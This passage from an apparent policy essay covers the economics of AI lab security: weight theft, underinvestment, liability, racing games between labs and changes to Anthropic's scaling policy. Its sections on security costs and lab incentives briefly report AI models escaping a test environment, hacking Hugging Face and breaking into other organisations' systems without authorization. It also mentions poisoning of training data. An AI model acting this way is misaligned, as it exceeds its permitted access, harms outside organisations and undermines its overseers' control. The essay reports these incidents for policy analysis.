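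Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k is 2 and that the reward is 10 for a bad hacker and 4 for a good one. The closed system has less competition, so choosing it raises a hacker's chance of being first by 30 percentage points. A bad hacker gains 3 on average, more than the cost of 2, and chooses the closed system. A good hacker would gain only 1.2 and stays with the open system, so closing the system has mostly driven away the people who would have helped.

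Park and Park prove that this happens in every equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by changing their choice. If someone finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be a bad hacker in the closed system than in the open one. In larger models with many hackers and systems, a bad hacker is also more likely overall to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system, provided there are enough hackers and bad ones are more common among those with the most to gain. If a fifth of hackers are bad, Park and Park estimate that between 6 and 4,303 hackers would be enough. The highest figure is for a case where good and bad hackers expect nearly the same rewards.

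The two-hacker proof fails if k is more than half the bad hacker's reward, because the closed system may then not be worth attacking. Very strong security is meant to raise costs that far, although frontier weights may be so valuable that a state would attack anyway. Another limit is that the model ends when someone finds a flaw, before any repair. Park and Park observe that AI now finds flaws faster than developers can repair them. They think this would strengthen their result by making honest reporting less rewarding. But reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so slow repairs also reduce the benefit of openness.

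None of this supports publishing weights. The model is about who first finds a flaw in a system, whereas weights are what the system protects. They are more like the key to a cipher than its design, and Kerckhoffs assumed the key would stay secret. Once a lab has published its weights, an honest researcher who finds a flaw can't repair everyone else's copies. The result does not cover algorithmic insights either. They are designs, but a rival who learns one can use it directly, without finding a flaw.

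The result does apply to the defences around the weights, such as the software that controls access to them. Park and Park's idea of openness includes promising not to sue honest researchers and paying them for the flaws they report. A lab can do both while keeping its weights secret. It can also let outsiders look for ways around a model's safeguards, but Hall and colleagues note that flaws in AI can be harder to repair than those in ordinary software. They add that publishing the measures a model is trained to maximise can make the model easier to game.

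Defenders may also need better AI than attackers have. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to study the release of new AI systems. In the model, public release leads to a race in which both sides improve and neither gets ahead, while a temporary lead for defenders makes society better off. The estimates of what AI can do come from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. The reasoning still supports security, since defenders have no head start if attackers can steal a new AI system on the first day.

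Such a head start will not last forever. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. It recommends resilience instead, which means spreading defences across society. Security can provide time to build those defences, but it can't replace them.

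### Which recommendations survive the objections

Labs should protect the weights of dangerous models against criminals and disloyal employees. The racing argument is no reason to let these people have the weights, and this protection does not require the isolation that would slow research most. Labs should also let staff use models without giving them copies of the weights, and pay outsiders to look for flaws in their defences. Governments and labs have good reason to fund secure chips and pilot data centres now, because these take years to develop and funding them doesn't commit anyone to using them.

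Running the most capable models at SL5 today is harder to justify. It is the best policy only if states are likely to steal the models otherwise, the added security slows development only modestly, and the leader would use much of the lead this protects to proceed more cautiously. The case for locking down most algorithmic insights also depends on whether a lab can keep them from a state without driving away the researchers who produce them. The case for hiding what the models can do is the weakest, because foreign spies may find out while the public does not.

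## Why a lab spends less on security than the public would want

A lab pays for its own security, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. If criminals use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer. If a foreign army uses it, the lab's whole country may suffer. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the one who makes the decision. A lab that counts only its own losses will buy less protection than the public would want, even if it is well run and judges the risks correctly.

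Brundage thinks companies have weaker incentives to prevent theft than to prevent accidents. A theft may never become known, so a company with lax security is unlikely to face much of a penalty for one.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much an owner should spend to protect information. The owner chooses the spending z that minimises

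z + S(z)L

where L is the loss from a breach and S(z) is the chance of a breach after spending z. (If an attack is not certain, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that someone attacks.) Each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The owner should stop when another dollar of security would save only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of S, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the owner expects without new security. Mathematicians later extended this result to every S that is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. The proof also assumes that the owner cares only about average losses and that new security has no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic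 losses, where an owner would reasonably pay extra to avoid the worst case.

Suppose a hypothetical lab's chance of theft is S(z) = 0.5/(1 + 0.01z), where z is its spending on new security in millions of dollars. With no new security, the chance is 50%, so if a theft would cost the lab $2 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion. The lab spends until an extra dollar of security saves exactly a dollar, which happens when (1 + 0.01z)² = 0.005L, where L is the loss from a theft in millions of dollars. With L at 2,000, the lab spends about $216 million, or 22% of its expected loss, and accepts a 16% chance of theft. For this S, the lab would never spend more than 25% of its expected loss, however large L is, compared with the general ceiling of 37%.

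If society as a whole, including the lab, would lose $20 billion, the right-hand side becomes 100, the best amount to spend is $900 million, and the chance of theft falls to 5%. The extra $684 million would reduce society's expected loss by about $2.2 billion, but the lab's own by only $216 million. A lab that spent the extra money for the public's benefit would be $468 million worse off. The public might want the lab to spend even more than $900 million, because the model doesn't include the public's wish to avoid a catastrophe.

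Fixed costs can make the gap larger. Much of what SL4 and SL5 require, such as a shielded building, is of little use half-finished. Suppose the building costs $700 million and cuts the chance of theft from 16% to 4%. That reduces society's expected losses by $2.4 billion but the lab's by only $240 million, so the lab builds nothing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar threshold even without fixed costs. In its model, a firm that uses AI spends nothing on AI-specific defences until the AI is capable enough, and a breach costly enough, for the first dollar to pay for itself. A firm that counts only its own losses can be below that threshold even if counting everyone's losses would put it far above.

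### Undetected thefts, delays and attackers who adapt

The basic model assumes that the owner bears the loss from every theft, that security costs only money, and that attackers do not react to it. The table shows what happens to the invented lab when each assumption fails.

| Change to the example | Best for the lab | Best for the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216 million; 16% chance of theft | $900 million; 5% |
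| Half of all thefts cost the lab nothing | $124 million; 22% | $900 million; 5% |
| Each dollar of security also causes $3 of delay | $58 million; 32% | $400 million; 10% |
| The attacker can keep trying | No new spending; 99% | $4.9 billion; the attacker gives up |

The second row covers thefts that nobody notices. They can't drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, so the lab may lose nothing, but the thief can do as much harm as in the first row.

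The third row adds the cost of slower work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", as Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat*. The table assumes that a delay costs the public as much as the lab, which overstates the public's loss because some of the money a late lab loses goes to a rival that wins its customers. With that corrected, the best spending for the public is more than $400 million, while the lab still wants to spend $58 million.

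The last row changes the answer most. It uses a model from *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), in which the attacker sees how good the defences are and then decides how many times to try. S is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs c and success is worth G, the attacker makes no attempts once S falls to about c/G, because the expected gain from an attempt is then no more than its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence.

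Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to a foreign state and each attempt to steal it costs the state $100 million. Without new security, the state makes about six attempts and almost certainly succeeds. Spending $216 million on security helps the lab very little, because the state makes about 17 attempts and still has a 94% chance of success. To deter the state, the lab would have to cut the success rate to 1% per attempt, which costs $4.9 billion. The lab would rather risk the $2 billion it would lose in a theft than spend that much, but the public would rather pay for deterrence because a theft would cost it $20 billion.

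Ebel and Mitra show that the best level of spending can jump in this way between "all in", "some" and "none", and that it can approach the full loss from a breach, far above the 37% ceiling. Their model probably overstates the state's chance of success, because it treats every attempt as independent. In practice, a failed attempt can alert the lab or expose a hacking tool that the state wanted to use again.

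*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers who use AI to find ways around whatever the defender has installed. Each dollar of defence then achieves less, and the best amount to spend is higher than in the Gordon-Loeb model. Bono also expects that a state with a great deal to gain will switch to simpler methods when a lab blocks the complex ones. If so, even $4.9 billion might not make the state give up.

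Bono also gives a reason why a lab might spend too much. Good security at one company can send the attacker to another, which helps the first company but not the public. Bono makes this economic argument without deriving it formally. This effect matters most when several labs have equally good models. A state that can't steal from one lab will then steal from the next, and the public gains much less from the first lab's security than the $20 billion example implies. If one lab is clearly ahead, a thief has no equal substitute, and the original argument that labs spend too little still holds.

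*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can spend money on finding flaws before attackers do and on ending intrusions faster. The paper proves that a defender who could deter an attacker may still do better by accepting some break-ins. Deterrence is worthwhile only if its cost is low enough relative to the ratio of the defender's loss to the attacker's gain. As frontier models become more capable, their value to a foreign state may rise faster than the lab's own loss from a theft, which would make deterring the state less worthwhile for the lab.

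In Majumdar and Chavan's model, ending an intrusion faster limits the damage. This is true when an attacker has hijacked an AI assistant, but a lab can't get its weights back once a thief has copied them, so a fast response to theft helps only while the copying is still going on. If a cap on outgoing data stretches the copying over 23 days, a lab that stops the thief after a week has lost less than a third of the weights.

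### Whether labs already have enough reason to protect their weights

Labs have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that theft can imperil a developer's business. The $2 billion loss assumed for the invented lab may therefore be too low. If the lab bore $10 billion of the $20 billion loss, it would spend about $607 million in the basic model, two-thirds of what the public wants, and accept a 7% chance of theft. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the lab's share of the harm, which nobody has measured.

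The lab's share of the harm also depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sells access to a copy takes the lab's customers, and Anthropic's campaign against distillation suggests that labs respond vigorously to this threat. An intelligence agency that uses a copy in secret may not cost the lab any sales. Commercial incentives should therefore produce better protection against criminals and industrial spies than against states.

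Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, made a similar prediction in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He expected commercial incentives to take labs to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. Labs were investing in security. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people. The ratings that the Financial Times reported in December 2026, at or just below SL3, fit his prediction.

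They would also be consistent with labs wanting SL4 but finding it too difficult. Some of Ladish's own examples show that well-motivated organisations can fail. The US government and its contractors spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into the less secure contractors first. Lapsus$, a hacking group that he describes as not far from a group of teenagers, stole source code that Nvidia and Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to protect. Better incentives would make labs try harder but would not guarantee success.

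A lab may invest too little in safety even when its customers are willing to pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. These businesses suffer when the model gives bad advice or offends people, so they will pay more for a safer one. But the supplier has to bargain with each of them over the price and keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may invest less than they would together pay for.

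Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers probably give a lab even less incentive to prevent theft. A business that uses a lab's AI model to answer enquiries can keep doing so after a spy copies the weights, so it has little reason to pay for better protection.

### Making labs pay for the harm

Liability addresses the externality directly. If courts made the hypothetical lab pay for all the harm from a theft, its loss would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. In the basic model, it would then choose to spend $900 million, and no official would have to tell it which security measures to buy.

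But a court can hold a lab liable only for thefts that come to light, and only if the harm can be traced to the stolen copy. If only one theft in four became known, damages would have to be four times the harm, or $80 billion for a harm of $20 billion, to give the lab the right incentive. Many companies could not pay that much. Liability would also give a lab a reason not to look for intruders, since finding a theft could expose it to damages. Regulators could avoid this problem by penalising labs for missing precautions, which they can check for before any theft occurs.

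Insurance could reinforce liability. An insurer that has to pay for thefts wants to inspect its customers and can charge careful ones less. Without liability, however, insurance covers only the lab's own losses, so the insurer has no reason to demand as much security as the public wants. An insured lab also has less to lose from a theft, so it may spend less on security unless its premium closely reflects how secure it is.

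Such a premium would be hard to set. Insurers normally rely on records of past losses, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. An insurer would have to use the same expert guesses as everyone else.

### Paying for security with public money

A subsidy lowers the price of security, so it works even if nobody discovers a theft. But it would have to be large. The invented lab bears a tenth of the harm, so it would choose to spend $900 million only if the government paid 90% of it, or $810 million. The government could save money by subsidising only what the lab spends above the $216 million it would have spent anyway, but it would need to know that figure. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies that benefit could help pay for a subsidy to the supplier.

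Subsidies do little about the delays that security causes. Suppose again that each dollar spent on security costs the lab $3 in lost time. Even if the government paid for all of the security, spending on it would rise only from $58 million to $83 million, because beyond that point the delays would cost the lab more than the added protection was worth to it. Subsidies therefore work best for measures that are expensive but hardly slow researchers down, such as developing more secure chips.

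The government could also provide some of the security itself. Ladish favours a partnership in which the government contributes money and expertise and the labs contribute their knowledge of AI. He guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which few companies would pay voluntarily. The government could share its classified intelligence about attackers too, because a lab without it may misjudge how likely theft is and spend even a generous subsidy on the wrong defences.

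## How competition between labs weakens security promises

Strict security slows a lab down. Public money can pay for guards and shielded buildings, but it can't restore the lead the lab loses, and how much it loses depends on whether its rivals slow down too. A lab may therefore refuse to promise strict security alone, even if it would welcome a rule that applied to every lab.

### A game with two labs

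Suppose two equal labs must each decide whether to adopt strict security without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how well a lab does overall, counting both its safety from theft and its market position.

| | Rival secures | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab secures | 3 | 0 |
| Lab does not | 2 | 1 |

Both labs do best if both secure, but a lab that secures alone gets nothing. If the rival secures with probability p, a lab's expected payoff is 3p if it secures and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it doesn't. Securing is therefore better only if p is greater than one half.

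The result changes if a lab gets 4 instead of 2 for not securing while its rival secures, perhaps because the faster lab can win most of the market. If p is the probability that the rival secures, not securing now brings 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the 3p from securing. A lab does better by not securing even if it is certain that its rival will secure. Both labs end up with 1, although they would each have had 3 if both had secured.

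Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is enough to solve the stag hunt, because neither lab has a reason to stop securing if it sees convincing evidence, such as an outside audit, that the other is securing too. In the prisoner's dilemma such evidence isn't enough, so the labs need enforcement. The penalty for not securing must be more than 1 if inspectors catch every cheat, and more than 2 if they catch only half. Enforcement also helps in the stag hunt, where a guaranteed penalty of 0.5 would lower how confident a lab must be that the other will secure from 50% to 25%.

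Trust becomes harder as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and one careless rival is enough to spoil the benefit of good security. Even if each rival has an independent 80% chance of adopting good security, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

It is hard to tell which game labs are in from what their leaders say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A lab would prefer a general pause in either game, since 3 is better than 1, but the games differ in whether it would keep its word once the others had paused.

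### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can change a written promise. The first version, from September 2023, listed dangerous abilities a model might reach and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

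Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes how it broadened. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

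Anthropic had also revised a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released its first ASL-3 model without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the company had defined the abilities that would trigger ASL-4.

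Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states, is now one of the recommendations for the industry. It applies to models that could help experts create weapons capable of killing far more people than past catastrophes did, and to models that could greatly speed up AI research.

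Anthropic's own list is more modest and no longer includes the language that implied a pause. The company will maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, run experimental projects on much stronger security, and keep central logs of all critical development work so that AI can search them for threats.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

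In its announcement of the change, Anthropic described three difficulties that together made the old policy hard to keep:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that they were safe but did not prove them dangerous. Slower laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
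- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible.

Only the second and third difficulties depend much on other people's choices. Better tests would help with the first even if Anthropic had no competitors. But the first makes the others worse, because a company that can't prove a danger will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act.

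### When Anthropic would still slow down

Anthropic's new policy contains conditional commitments, promises that apply only if some condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. They cover models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

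These commitments cover the two easiest cases. A lab with a clear lead loses little by waiting, and a lab whose rivals are all careful is in the left-hand column of the game, with p close to 1. The hard case is a close race in which at least one rival is careless or the other labs can't tell whether it is. In that case, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt as cheaply as a competitor, and it does not promise to delay to do so.

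Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy was conditional both before and after the change. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were lax. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if its competitors are careful or far behind.

Labs' initial level of security matters most when they know little about each other. If two labs start with strong security and each would relax only on evidence that the other has relaxed, both stay secure as long as neither sees such evidence. If they start with weak security and each waits for evidence that the other has improved, neither improves.

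Anthropic says that labs under a credible safety regime would not need to protect their model weights from each other. The security a lab needs would then depend on who had joined the regime, so an agreement could make security cheaper as well as fairer.

### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a believable warning to everyone else because of what Anthropic would have given up. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but goes ahead anyway would not have the same effect.

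They also worry that other companies could now follow this example and weaken their promises without adding anything in return. By their count, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. Some people had also taken the pause for a firm commitment, and trusted Anthropic less when they learned it wasn't one.

Critics respond to Anthropic's collective action argument in two ways. They say that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also say that Anthropic should still make promises it could easily keep whatever its rivals did, such as having a minimum number of staff work on its safety goals, or requiring board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

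Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to drop the old promise openly. They argue that it would otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or used its exit clause, which would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold when crossing it would be expensive. Williams and Freund welcome the new risk reports, which explain decisions to proceed and cover some models used only inside the company. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. But the company still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

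The defence of withdrawing a promise is convincing about honesty but less so about security. A lab that was unlikely to keep its promise gives up little by withdrawing it, but its rivals may still lose something, because in a stag hunt even a doubtful promise can make them more confident that the lab will invest in security. If Anthropic's old policy made a competitor 55% confident that Anthropic would do so, and the new policy makes the competitor only 45% confident, the competitor's best choice changes from investing in security to not investing.

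### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

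The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of the framework's measures "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them.

OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old policy because it starts with the stronger safeguards and puts the burden on OpenAI to justify lowering them. Google DeepMind's clause is closer to Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than a careless rival, which stops it from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level but lets it come close. If two labs both kept this promise, neither could use the other as an excuse to lower its safeguards, because they can't both be the more protective one.

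All three companies have thus reserved the right to do less than they recommend if others do less. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless developer could release several careful ones from their promises. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether that developer was careless.

### How quickly labs learn what their rivals are doing

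Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much depends on what labs can see. Two firms improve a dangerous technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Until both firms stop, a disaster could permanently end their profits at any moment, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is.

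A firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how likely a disaster is in the meantime. It stops advancing when the risk equals the gain. Competition makes it stop later, because progress also takes market share from its rival.

In one example, with time in arbitrary units, progress raises a firm's profits by 30% per unit of time even if its market share stays the same. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit and grows steadily. The formulas imply that a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units, when the disaster rate had reached 0.43. Two evenly matched firms can continue until 3.5 units, when the rate reaches 0.80.

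The firms still stop, because each sees immediately when the other has stopped and has no reason to go on alone. If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing. In a second example, when the delay averages more than 15 units, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, and neither can gain by stopping first.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks that its rival may be irrational and never stop. With the second example's numbers and an average delay of two units, their formulas give these results:

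| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race to disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms will probably stop; at 50%, the chance that they race forever is at most 4% |

These thresholds are far below the 50% in the two-lab game because the firms gain much more from cooperating. Stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much to them as racing. If the reward in the two-lab game when both labs secure were 10 instead of 3, a lab would need only 11% confidence in its rival. Convincing labs that the danger is real may therefore help as much as convincing them to trust each other.

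Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also backfire. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, both may stop together at an agreed time. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait and check that the other has stopped, so neither does. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than 0.6 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could thus undermine an agreement between labs that barely trust each other.

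The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for real labs. In the model, firms know exactly how the risk grows and can't restart once they stop. A real lab can resume training the next day. Fudenberg and Koh note that allowing restarts would remove their limit on how far a race can go, although the threat of resuming might also persuade a rival to stop earlier.

### How people behave in a simulated race

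Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under similar pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

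Unsafe development also paid better in every round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback for a player who always chose unsafe development was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who chose it less often faced a proportionally lower risk.

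Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, which were that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, in a model that also accounts for the players' positions and the player's own last move. This is the pattern to expect from the two-lab game, since a rival's carelessness is evidence that it will be careless again.

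The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just chosen safely, but this result was borderline. It was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

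The players' situation differed from that of labs in three important ways. The players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a lab can hardly see how well its rival protects its model weights. Unsafe development endangered only the player who chose it. Two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones, so the per-round payoffs gave them no shared reason to be cautious.

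### Why Anthropic could afford a six-week delay

Nine months after declining to promise a pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, would begin in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company would use the time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values.

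Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic insights.

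The six-week delay was a real sacrifice. According to Mathur, leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. Mint also cites an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay would have the year before.

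Money may be one of several reasons Anthropic was able to delay training its latest model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. A lab with that much cash can survive a late product. But cash doesn't stop customers from moving to a better model, so it can only be part of the explanation.

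Anthropic also had more reason to expect restraint from its rivals than in February. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk then expressed support, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, which is better evidence of restraint than an endorsement because holding back a finished model is expensive.

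Incidents had also changed the labs' incentives. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by suspending some of its riskier training for several weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, but a lab that has just found 18,000 flaws in its own systems has a selfish reason to fix them before it trains a more valuable model.

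A reputation for care can also help a lab recruit staff and influence its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method but objects that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

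In the two-lab game, all these benefits raise the payoff for securing alone. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, a lab needs only 33% confidence that its rival will also secure, instead of 50%. If it rises above 1, securing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A six-week delay may meet that condition even if isolating a whole training cluster for months does not. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation mattered most.

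Delaying once was also easier than promising delays in advance, because a promise has to hold even if a careless rival has just caught up. In November, Anthropic could look at its finances and competitors before choosing a delay that suited those circumstances. The delay therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's policy, and it gives rivals only limited assurance about the next model.

The same essay roughly shows how much further Anthropic would go if other companies had to follow. Amodei proposes a law barring much more capable new models from contributing to research on improving future models for their first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that ignores them can put the public at risk.

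Some critics think even the proposed laws would be too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

### Shared capability thresholds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the open letter, has proposed that labs share capability thresholds. If labs agreed on which abilities called for stronger protection, each would know when the others were supposed to act. A lab could then promise to meet SL4 at a given threshold without fearing that its rivals would define the threshold differently.

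A shared threshold would help most in a stag hunt, where labs want to act together and mainly need a common signal. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that reached the threshold would still gain by ignoring it. Amodei's version would legally bar a lab from training or deploying a model beyond a specified threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Even a voluntary agreement may need the government's help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei's September plan includes an exemption from competition law so that labs can agree on limits.

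Anthropic's experience suggests that measurement would be the hardest part. The company could not always tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, and a lab facing an expensive requirement has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could make that judgement instead, and could tell other labs sooner when a lab had crossed a threshold without the agreed protection. Amodei has called for such evaluators, and Altman has said OpenAI will accept them.

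## Why rival labs tell each other little about threats and failures

The main drawback of warning rivals about a new kind of attack is what a competitor could do with the information. Sending the warning takes far less effort than strict security, since a lab could do it in an afternoon without slowing its own research or building anything.

### What a lab gives up by warning a competitor

Suppose a lab spends three weeks tracing a problem to harmful material that someone planted in a public dataset to corrupt the models trained on it. If the lab warns a rival that uses the same dataset, it saves the rival those three weeks. The rival also learns which data the lab trains on, which is part of how the lab builds its models, and could tell customers or journalists that the lab trained a model on poisoned data. If that model later harms somebody, the warning is written evidence of when the lab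 knew about the problem.

The lab also has to trust whoever passes the warning on. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two incidents at CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. A hacker intercepted CERT's documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Another company cut ties with CERT after accusing it of leaking the company's findings to potential competitors.

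### When sharing replaces security spending

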